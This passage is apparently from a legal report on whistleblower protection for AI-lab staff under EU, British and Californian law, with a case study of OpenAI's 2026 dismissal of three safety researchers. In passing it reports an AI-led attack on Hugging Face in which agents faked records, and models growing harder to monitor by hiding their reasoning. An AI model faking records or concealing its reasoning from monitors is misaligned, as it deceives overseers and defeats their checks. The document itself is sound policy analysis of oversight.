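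An OpenAI employee in Dublin who reported the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have done so about two weeks before Article 87 of the AI Act applied. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission held that protection did not automatically extend to reports of AI Act breaches before 2 August. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued, plausibly, that the Directive already covered the Act as a product-safety law, but few employees would have wanted to risk their jobs on that argument.

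Protection is still somewhat uncertain because it depends on national law. In their guide to the Directive for AI workers, Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower statutes. They also cite a 2024 Commission report that found several national laws deficient, including in their protection against retaliation. National courts must interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as they can, so a worker in a country that has not yet added the AI Act would have a good argument for protection, but might have to go to court to make it.

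### Contractors, shareholders and evaluation firms

The Directive protects anyone who learned of a breach through work. That includes employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. The same protection extends to people who help a whistleblower in confidence, and to colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the whistleblower's report.

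Unlike SB 53 and the proposed federal act, the Directive also protects organisations that a whistleblower owns or works for. The reprisals it forbids include cancelling a contract for services, so an evaluation firm in Paris could have its own claim against a developer that cancelled its contract because one of its testers had gone to the authorities.

A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. It can be one that has already happened or one that is very likely to happen. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. Motive is irrelevant, but countries must punish people who knowingly report something false.

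### Internal reports, official reports and going public

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, keep the whistleblower's identity confidential and explain within three months what they are doing about the report. Each EU country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified still has protection.

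Workers may report to the authorities without telling their employer, while workers in New York must usually try a supervisor first. The authority has three months to respond, or six in complicated cases. Workers who report to EU bodies, such as the Commission, get the same protection as those who report to national authorities.

Article 15 protects disclosure to the public, including the press, in three situations:

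- The person reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that an official report would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

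Koivula and Koch's guide suggests that an unanswered internal report is enough for the first situation, but the Directive requires a report to an authority, whether or not the person reported internally first. An employee who complained to a manager, waited three months and then called a journalist would need to fit one of the other two situations.

Article 15 legally grants something close to what the Right to Warn signatories had asked AI companies to allow voluntarily. It would have helped Jacob Coxon very little even if he had worked in Europe, because his general warning did not identify a breach.

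### Confidentiality and the burden of proof

Under Article 21, a whistleblower who follows the Directive's rules does not break any duty of confidentiality and is not liable for the disclosure, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the breach. This protection is much stronger than the American immunity for trade secrets. A company cannot avoid it with an exit agreement, because nobody can sign away rights under the Directive.

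Article 21 also protects the person from liability for how they got the documents, unless getting them was a crime in itself, such as hacking. The necessity condition is probably the more important limit. An evaluator who sends the authorities one test report should be safe, but one who publishes the whole report in a newspaper, including the model's instructions for growing a pathogen, would struggle to explain why publishing the instructions was necessary.

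Under the Directive, a whistleblower who goes to court has to prove only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had good grounds. The worker therefore doesn't have to meet the first step of California's contributing-factor test, although the Directive doesn't hold the employer to California's "clear and convincing" standard. The presumption refers only to harm to the person who reported, so a relative or an evaluation firm might have to prove the company's motive.

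The remedies are full compensation and, where appropriate, a temporary court order while the case continues. National law sets the details. Ireland, for example, limits compensation for an unfairly dismissed whistleblower to five years' pay.

### What the AI Act requires developers to evaluate

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models powerful enough to cause widespread harm. The Act presumes a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

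The duty to mitigate makes Article 55 much broader than SB 53. A developer that finds a serious danger and does nothing may be breaking EU law even if its safety framework didn't commit it to act. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about the theft of model weights would also fit easily under Article 55.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how companies should assess and reduce risks. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and to run lighter tests throughout its development. If they judge a risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the risk again.

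The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

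A cyberattack is reportable even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face seems to meet these standards, although California's officials decided that it fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI could reply that the AI Act didn't cover the unreleased model that led the attack. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals. But OpenAI ran several models in that test, and once the Act covers a model, the code applies for that model's whole life.

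The code's protection against retaliation is limited. Signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", and the code gives seven examples of what that might look like. One is telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy. Another is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Since these are only examples, a company could retaliate and still argue that its risk culture was healthy overall, though it would struggle to argue this convincingly.

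The example about retaliation is still broader than the Directive, because it covers information about risks, not just breaches, and protects "any person" who got the information through work for the company, wherever they live. It does not give that person a right to sue, but officials could treat a dismissal as evidence that the company was not following the code.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

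The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel for insiders on 24 November 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had asked for one. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they named whistleblower protection as one of the gaps in the AI Act.

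According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. Officials can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to decide within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to explain what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advised on the tool's policies, reports that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying details.

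The AI Office can judge a technical report better than most of the American recipients can. It had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The code's drafters had wanted that unit to have 100. The office can also act on what it learns. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

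Nobody outside the AI Office seems to know how much insiders use the tool. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, noted that no figures had appeared by early 2026. Under the Directive, member states are to send the Commission yearly statistics on the reports their authorities receive, but this rule doesn't apply to the AI Office. Even a count would be useful. An unused channel might mean that developers are behaving well or that their staff don't trust it.

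### One test result in Dublin and San Francisco

Suppose an AI company has two evaluators, one in Dublin on an Irish contract and one in San Francisco on a Californian contract. They share a test result showing that a model the company already sells in Europe helps amateurs correct their mistakes in making a biological weapon. Their managers read the result, add no safeguards and keep selling the model.

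| | Dublin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| What she may report | A failure to mitigate a systemic risk, in breach of Article 55; under Irish law, also a danger to health or safety | A breach of SB 53, or a catastrophic danger if she is a covered employee |
| To whom | The company, an Irish authority or the AI Office; the public in some cases | The company, the state Attorney General or a federal authority |
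| If she sends the test report to the AI Office | No liability if sending it was necessary to reveal the breach | Possible dismissal and a trade-secret lawsuit |
| If the company fires her | The company must justify the dismissal | She must first show that a protected report contributed to it |

The Dublin evaluator is in a strong position because the company's inaction is itself probably a breach of EU law. The AI Office is the natural recipient of her report because it supervises these models directly. Koivula and Koch thought that a report through a national authority would carry the strongest protection. But in 2025 Ireland had not yet designated a body to receive reports about AI, so her report would have gone to the country's general Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

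She could also argue that going public immediately is justified, because a biological attack would cause irreversible damage and the model is already on sale. It would be wiser to give a newspaper the finding without the technical details. Telling the AI Office first would be wiser still, since a court might ask why she hadn't.

Her San Francisco colleague may use the AI Office's tool too, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative believes European law would not protect her from retaliation. Koivula and Koch likewise think protection applies only if EU law governs the working relationship, which would cover someone who lived in California but had an Irish contract. The text of the Directive is less clear, because it sets no condition about nationality, residence or contract. But the Directive works through the laws of member states, and an Irish court would be reluctant to decide whether a Californian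 company had fairly dismissed a Californian employee.

American law generally doesn't protect her either. The AI Act is not a state or federal law, so section 1102.5 does not protect a report that a company broke it. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among the recipients of protected reports, and the federal immunity for trade secrets would not normally cover disclosures to officials in Brussels. She might gain protection by also reporting to the SEC, but only if the company had misled its shareholders about the test.

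It may be simplest for the Dublin evaluator to make the report. The Directive lets her report a breach by another organisation she deals with at work, so it doesn't matter if the American parent company is responsible. If the company then punished the San Francisco colleague for helping, the colleague could cite the Directive's protection for colleagues and helpers, but it is doubtful that she could enforce it against an American employer. The colleague should probably take her own copy of the result to California's Attorney General.

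### Dangers that breach no duty under the AI Act

The Commission uses the AI Office's tool to invite reports about breaches of the AI Act and about "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Directive covers breaches of EU law, so it may not protect an employee who reports a danger that does not involve one. An employee could easily read the invitation as a promise of protection.

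Article 55 narrows the gap considerably in practice, because its duty to mitigate systemic risks is so general that anyone who finds a serious danger in a powerful model and sees the company ignore it will usually have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The Directive may also cover reports about dangerous AI products under older EU laws on product safety or personal data.

Models that a company uses only internally are the biggest exception. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether a report about the risks of these models would qualify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that the rules can reach a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes the code for a company's commercial products might therefore be covered, but one that only helps with research into future models might not be, even though an employee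 might reasonably worry about it more. The employee could argue that keeping a dangerous model in-house defeats the purpose of the Act, but staying outside a law's scope doesn't usually count as evading it.

Countries may protect more disclosures than the EU Whistleblower Directive requires. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers danger to the health or safety of any individual, whether or not the danger breaks a law. An AI evaluator in Dublin who reported such a danger could therefore rely on Irish law even if the company had never sold the model in Europe, while an evaluator in a country that adopted only the Directive's minimum could not.

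### British law on danger to health or safety

Ireland borrowed much of its list from the United Kingdom, where the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The EU's Directive does not apply there, because the UK left the EU before the deadline for carrying it out. The British rules matter to AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and several American developers have offices there. The five questions have these answers in Great Britain:

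1. The law protects employees, agency workers and some contractors. It generally leaves out people who run their own businesses, as well as shareholders and volunteers.
2. They may report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to the health or safety of "any individual", among other things. The danger may be in another country.
3. They may go to their employer, to a lawyer for advice or to an official body "prescribed" for the subject. They may go to anyone else, including a journalist, only under stricter conditions.
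4. They need a reasonable belief that the information tends to show the danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. For a prescribed body, they must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true.
5. They can claim compensation from an employment tribunal, with no upper limit. A dismissed employee who applies within seven days can also ask the tribunal to keep the contract going until the hearing.

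An evaluator in London who thinks that a model could help someone kill 40 people therefore doesn't have to show that a law was broken or that there would be more than 50 victims. She does have to show that health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". An appeal tribunal has read "likely", in another part of the same list, to mean more probable than not, a standard that few AI catastrophes would meet. Her best answer is that she has to show only that people are likely to be in danger, not that they are likely to die. A model on public sale that helps with weapons arguably endangers people already. The argument is weaker for a model that might become dangerous after another year of training.

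Retaliation is harder to prove in the UK than in the EU. A dismissed employee wins only if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, so an employer with mixed motives may escape liability. For lesser punishments, such as a demotion, the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer's decision.

### Which British body could receive an AI report?

The UK government keeps a list of prescribed bodies, each of which takes whistleblowers' reports on its own subjects. The Information Commissioner takes reports about personal data, and the communications regulator Ofcom takes those about online safety. The Health and Safety Executive and local councils take reports about dangers to the public from people's work, which on a literal reading includes training a model. Members of Parliament may also receive reports on the subjects assigned to the other bodies on the list.

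An AI evaluator can therefore probably find a prescribed recipient, but not a suitable one. For example, a council inspector who checks offices for fire hazards and bad wiring could do little with a report on pathogen design. The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate because it is a government body that tests advanced models and has staff who could understand such a report. As of 2025 it was not on the list of prescribed recipients, perhaps because it is a research body and not a regulator.

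A worker who goes to the Institute anyway has to meet the same conditions as one who goes to a newspaper. She must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must show that the disclosure was reasonable in the circumstances. Unless the matter is exceptionally serious, she must also have already reported it to her employer or a prescribed body, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A report on biological weapons should count as exceptionally serious, and a tribunal would probably find a government testing body a more reasonable choice than the press. But she would have to win those arguments after losing her job. Ministers could remove the problem by adding the Institute to the list of prescribed bodies by order, without a new Act of Parliament.

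Recent British reforms do not help someone who wants to report a dangerous AI model. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made sexual harassment an explicit ground for a protected disclosure from April 2026. It also bans agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, though the ban is due to take effect later. However, British law already voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

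Two proposals from 2025 would do more. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried to use the employment bill to create an Office of the Whistleblower, which would support whistleblowers and set standards for how organisations treat them. Parliament passed the bill without it. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to create an AI Authority. The authority would be a natural recipient for reports about AI, but the government would still have to add it to the list of prescribed persons.

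## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

American whistleblower laws protect reports to regulators, police and managers, but none lists private organisations that test AI models. The omission became important around the end of September 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, the evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

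### From the first reports to November 2026

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can still monitor how advanced models reason. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they act, so a person or another AI system can check it for signs of deception. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after the dismissals, warns that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor in this way. Korbak had investigated why this was happening in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and had earlier helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

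On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra and the concerns it raised. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. That month all three researchers posted on X to highlight safety concerns or urge AI companies to pace their development, according to CNBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

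The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October, reporting that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement that day, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI accused them of acting "outside established company procedures". Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

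The researchers published their letter on 8 October and addressed it to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI replied on X the next morning that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

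OpenAI does not appear to have explained the dismissals further since. On 16 November, the day California sued the company, OpenAI announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would work inside the company as assessors. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work, but it has kept tight control over it.

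### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI has commented on the three researchers only as a group, while each of them has given a separate explanation. The table draws on the letter, Bot Mutiny and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026).

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| General reason | A "pattern of misconduct" that included several breaches of its information policies | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time |
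| Korbak | No separate reason given in public | OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR |
| Balesni | No separate reason given in public | He shared material for joint work with other companies, after removing sensitive details and checking with his managers |
| Wang | No separate reason given in public | OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email |
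| Retaliation | "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests |

One of OpenAI's research leaders denied that the dismissals were retaliation in an internal memo, which the company gave to the news site TechCrunch. The research leader also praised the three for their contributions to safety and agreed with their recommendations. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects employees who raise concerns.

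The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Korbak's conversations with METR could have been one item on a longer list, and the person who dismissed him may have mentioned only that item. But OpenAI has not made its accusations specific, so the researchers can't rebut them and no one else can assess them.

Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department did not remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She says her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Her account should be the easiest to check, because her request to IT and her message to the executive should both have left records. OpenAI has not publicly contradicted her, but that proves little, because employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals.

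The three also deny leaking to The Information. They say the article damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor, which would have been a good reason not to leak. They mention rumours about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised the memo with them.

Several facts that would matter in court are still unknown:

- what information each of the three shared, and with whom (OpenAI has not named the outside organisation, and only Korbak has linked his dismissal to METR)
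- which written rules they broke, and whether those rules existed at the time
- whether senior people approved Balesni's outside work, as he understood them to have done
- whether any of the three had told a manager that OpenAI was breaking the law or creating a catastrophic danger

### The five questions and Charlie Bullock's view

On the public evidence, the five questions have these answers under California law:

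1. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protected all three as employees. Korbak and Balesni were very probably covered employees under SB 53 as well, since they had investigated a loss of control. Wang's work on safety cases probably qualified her too.
2. Nobody has shown that the information revealed a violation of law or a specific catastrophic danger.
3. METR and other outside evaluators are not proper recipients under either law. OpenAI's executives and directors probably are.
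4. The three needed reasonable cause to believe that they were reporting a violation or a catastrophic danger. Their letter doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.
5. They could seek damages and perhaps their jobs back, but only after satisfying the other four conditions.

A claim based only on messages to METR therefore fails on the third question, even if the messages contained clear evidence of a crime.

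Charlie Bullock of LawAI reached the same conclusion in a post that Nolan quotes. He wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to someone inside the company, but not those who go to "private third parties or the press". He knew of no law that would protect a disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He said he would not judge the dismissals until he knew what the researchers had shared. He had taken a similar view earlier when he defended the short list of recipients in the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

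Bullock's reading of the law also applies outside California. New York's section 740, the federal immunity for trade secrets and the proposed federal act all omit private evaluators from their lists of recipients. A confidential message to an evaluator doesn't fit easily into any of the EU Whistleblower Directive's channels either.

British law is the exception because it can protect a disclosure to anyone if the worker meets stricter conditions. It also treats a report to an outsider as a report to the employer if the worker followed a procedure the employer had authorised. If Korbak had worked in London and OpenAI had authorised a procedure for raising concerns with METR, a report of danger to METR might have had the same protection as a report to his manager. But a company that allows an employee to answer an evaluator's questions has not necessarily authorised the employee to raise concerns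 with the evaluator.

### Was talking to METR part of Korbak's job?

"Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. If OpenAI had approved the conversations it fired him for, the dismissal was unfair, but an at-will employer may generally fire someone for doing what it asked. Permission would help him more if OpenAI sued him over trade secrets, since disclosing a secret with its owner's consent is not misuse.

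Korbak could try to base a whistleblower claim on the permission by arguing that METR was effectively part of the company. Section 1102.5 protects reports to a colleague with the power to investigate the problem, and OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate. A court would probably reject this argument, because METR's staff were not OpenAI's employees and the investigation was useful because they were independent. The section also protects reports made as part of ordinary duties, but this doesn't help Korbak because it doesn't expand the list of people to whom a protected report can be made.

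If a court accepted METR as a recipient and Korbak's messages had reported a violation of law, he would need to show under the contributing-factor test that the report played a part in his dismissal. By his account, OpenAI told him it did. He would have to prove that conversation without a written record, but his own testimony would count as evidence.

OpenAI might argue that it objected to how he communicated, for instance through an unapproved channel, and not to what he reported. It would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him for the same breach of procedure even if he had reported nothing illegal. This could be difficult, because the letter describes internal policies for the investigation as "being developed in real time". If the rules were still changing, OpenAI would struggle to show that it always dismissed people who broke them.

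SB 53 might give him a different claim, because it binds large developers to the promises in their safety frameworks. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to answer evaluators fully, an employee it fired for doing so could argue that the dismissal violated public policy. A general statement that the company works with evaluators would not be enough.

### Did OpenAI fire them for earlier objections?

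Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety first. A claim on that basis would be more promising because it could rest on what they said inside the company. Executives and directors are proper recipients of such disclosures, so the dispute would be over the content of the objections and OpenAI's motive.

The first difficulty is what the three could have reported under SB 53. The act covers departures from OpenAI's published framework and a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The general observation that models are getting harder to monitor is probably too vague to qualify. A warning that a particular model was concealing its reasoning and was able to attack critical computer systems would be much closer to what the act requires.

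The letter quotes a public statement by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that monitorability is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The statement would help the researchers show that any similar belief they held was reasonable. It would also help OpenAI, which could argue that it had no reason to fire people for repeating what one of its own leaders had said.

If the three had made a protected report internally, the timing would favour them. California presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected report, and that window would reach back to the beginning of July and cover the whole Hugging Face investigation. It is less clear whether the presumption applies to reports under SB 53 of dangers that break no law. Even without it, a dismissal a few weeks after a report could persuade a court that the report was a contributing factor.

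OpenAI can reasonably reply that if it dismissed people for objecting to the pace of AI development, it would probably have dismissed many more. According to the letter, 394 of its employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which popularised a term Wang had coined. This reply is not conclusive, since a company can tolerate a petition and still dismiss the people it finds most troublesome.

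At the second step of the test, OpenAI would have to produce the details it has kept from the press. It would need to identify the rules, show that each researcher broke them, and explain how it had treated others who did the same. If colleagues had sent METR similar material and kept their jobs, OpenAI's case would be much weaker. The outcome could also differ among the three researchers. If the email Wang opened by mistake were the whole case against her, it would be hard to call the evidence clear and convincing. If she had also copied confidential files, OpenAI might win easily.

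California's law on employees' political activities might protect the researchers' posts on X, which Section 1102.5 doesn't cover. A public campaign to slow AI development looks more political than Leopold Aschenbrenner's private conversations about who would run AGI. The researchers would still have to show that OpenAI punished them for the campaign.

The other theory concerns California's investigation of OpenAI, which was already under way in September. The attorney general served a subpoena on the company on 30 September, the day before news of the dismissals broke. Section 1102.5 also protects suspected whistleblowers, so if OpenAI dismissed Korbak or Balesni because it feared they would tell the state what they had learned about the attack, they could have a claim even if they had reported nothing. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI had this motive, and its inquiry into the three researchers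 had presumably begun before the subpoena arrived. Internal emails about the decision could show whether it did, and the researchers could request them in a lawsuit.

### Could the unclear rules be illegal in themselves?

The researchers' main complaint is that nobody told them what the limits were. They write that if conduct "considered normal last month" can now lead to dismissal, their former colleagues have to guess what they can safely do. They ask OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

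Section 1102.5 and SB 53 both forbid company rules that block protected reports. A rule against unapproved contact with METR does not on its face block such reports, and OpenAI's published policy expressly allows staff to report to the authorities.

The researchers could argue that employees don't read rules as closely as lawyers do. After seeing a security guard escort Korbak out over his dealings with an evaluator that OpenAI had invited, a cautious employee might decide not to talk to any outsider, including the attorney general. That is plausible, but a court would probably want a rule that restricted employees' reports to the government. OpenAI would also invoke section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets.

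The contributing-factor test would not be enough for this claim to succeed. The researchers would have to show that OpenAI's enforcement of an illegal policy contributed to their dismissal. Even if part of the policy illegally restricted reports to the government, OpenAI could say that it had enforced the part about private organisations instead. It would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them under a properly worded rule, which should not be very hard if they did share secrets without permission.

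Federal labour law may be more useful to the staff who remain. The National Labor Relations Act generally protects employees, except supervisors, when they discuss their working conditions together. That includes jointly asking what they may say to evaluators and what will get them fired.

### Should the law protect disclosures to outside evaluators?

The best argument for protection is that evaluators may understand a warning better than officials do. California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face attack was not a critical safety incident before METR published its evidence that the agents had faked records. An employee who had noticed the faked records in July would have done better to show them to METR than to a state office with little experience of AI agents.

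Employees can also correct the information management gives an evaluator. An evaluator can study only the records it receives and may not know which ones are missing. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of employee interviews, "They tell you what you're missing." METR found gaps in OpenAI's data on its own, but an insider could have pointed them out at the start.

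The argument against protection is that a company would lose control of its secrets to safety organisations, which anyone can set up and which have none of an attorney general's legal powers or public duties. Evaluators may also work for several competing developers, and people move between evaluators and AI companies, as Balesni did. Some evaluators have commercial ties. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models and is now one of OpenAI's assessors, reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion.

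Trade secrets are particularly hard to separate from safety information here. Whether people can monitor a model may depend on its architecture, the basic design that a rival would most like to know. An employee who wants to warn an evaluator that a new design hides the model's reasoning may have to explain the design. In the weapons example, by contrast, an evaluator could report the test result without revealing how the model works.

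A broad right for employees to talk to evaluators could reduce outside testing. No American law requires OpenAI to give METR access, and if inviting an evaluator allowed every employee to share anything with it, company lawyers would advise against inviting one.

These objections are better reasons to limit protection than to deny it. A law could protect disclosures only to evaluators approved by a public agency, and require those evaluators to meet security standards and keep what they learn confidential. It could cover evidence of a violation or a serious danger but exclude model weights. Protection should not depend on whether the company had already hired the evaluator, because the most secretive companies would then face the least scrutiny.

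Bullock's position suggests a simpler solution: leave the list of recipients alone and bring the expertise into government. The attorney general could hire METR or a similar organisation to assess employees' reports. Employees would still be reporting to a protected recipient, and the state could set the terms of secrecy. SB 53 would probably need a small amendment, because it does not expressly let the attorney general share these reports with private experts. This seems the better first step for California, provided that the state pays for the experts. If it doesn't, employees will keep taking their warnings to outsiders who understand them, without legal protection.

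### Evaluators' access under contract

AI companies are giving outside evaluators access on terms the companies negotiate themselves. In September, Anthropic promised to let evaluators such as METR check its safety practices and models. According to NPR, an outside report in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development has caused concern among researchers.

OpenAI had published what it wanted from assessors on 22 September, in four priority areas and seven principles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles include time to fix problems before publication. The agreements announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover four organisations. Their work, as described by the organisations and in passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is as follows:

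| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including what its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
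| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The assessors will see much more than outsiders normally do, including unreleased models and training records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits on its work as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

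Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states the pilot's restrictions. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would rule out findings about a model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and one of the bodies the dismissed researchers wrote to.

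Transluce also writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's September promise, but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it. He thinks it plausibly meets OpenAI's separate commitments under the White House Accord. Von Arx complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

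The most important terms for employees cover their conversations with Apollo. OpenAI approves certain people in advance to speak with Apollo, and Apollo's assessors may ask for permission to talk to more. If anyone who hasn't been approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

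These rules partly meet the researchers' request for clarity. An approved employee now has good evidence of permission to talk, which Korbak may have lacked. But the rules make an assessor a poor choice for a confidential warning. An employee not on the approved list who wants to report that managers are hiding something would have to do so with the company's knowledge. The confirmation requirement has a reasonable purpose, which is to keep rumours out of published reports, but it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its employees have been saying.

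Permission under a contract is not legal protection. OpenAI can narrow the list or decline to renew the agreements. Section 1102.5 also doesn't cover disclosures to Apollo, even when an approved employee reports an illegal practice. That employee should also tell a manager or the attorney general, because either report could be protected.

### Reactions, the chilling effect and legal action

Greg Casar, the Democratic congressman who had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, called the dismissals "outrageous". He wrote that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation. In late October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers. Casar may be right about OpenAI's motive, but the three researchers would legally be whistleblowers only if they had made a protected disclosure, and nobody has yet identified one.

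Forlini reports that the dismissals also caused argument inside OpenAI. Wang said the message to remaining employees was that they could be dismissed next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak, or to work as they had before. OpenAI said in its memo that it has always encouraged people to raise concerns. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions for the new assessors unacceptable.

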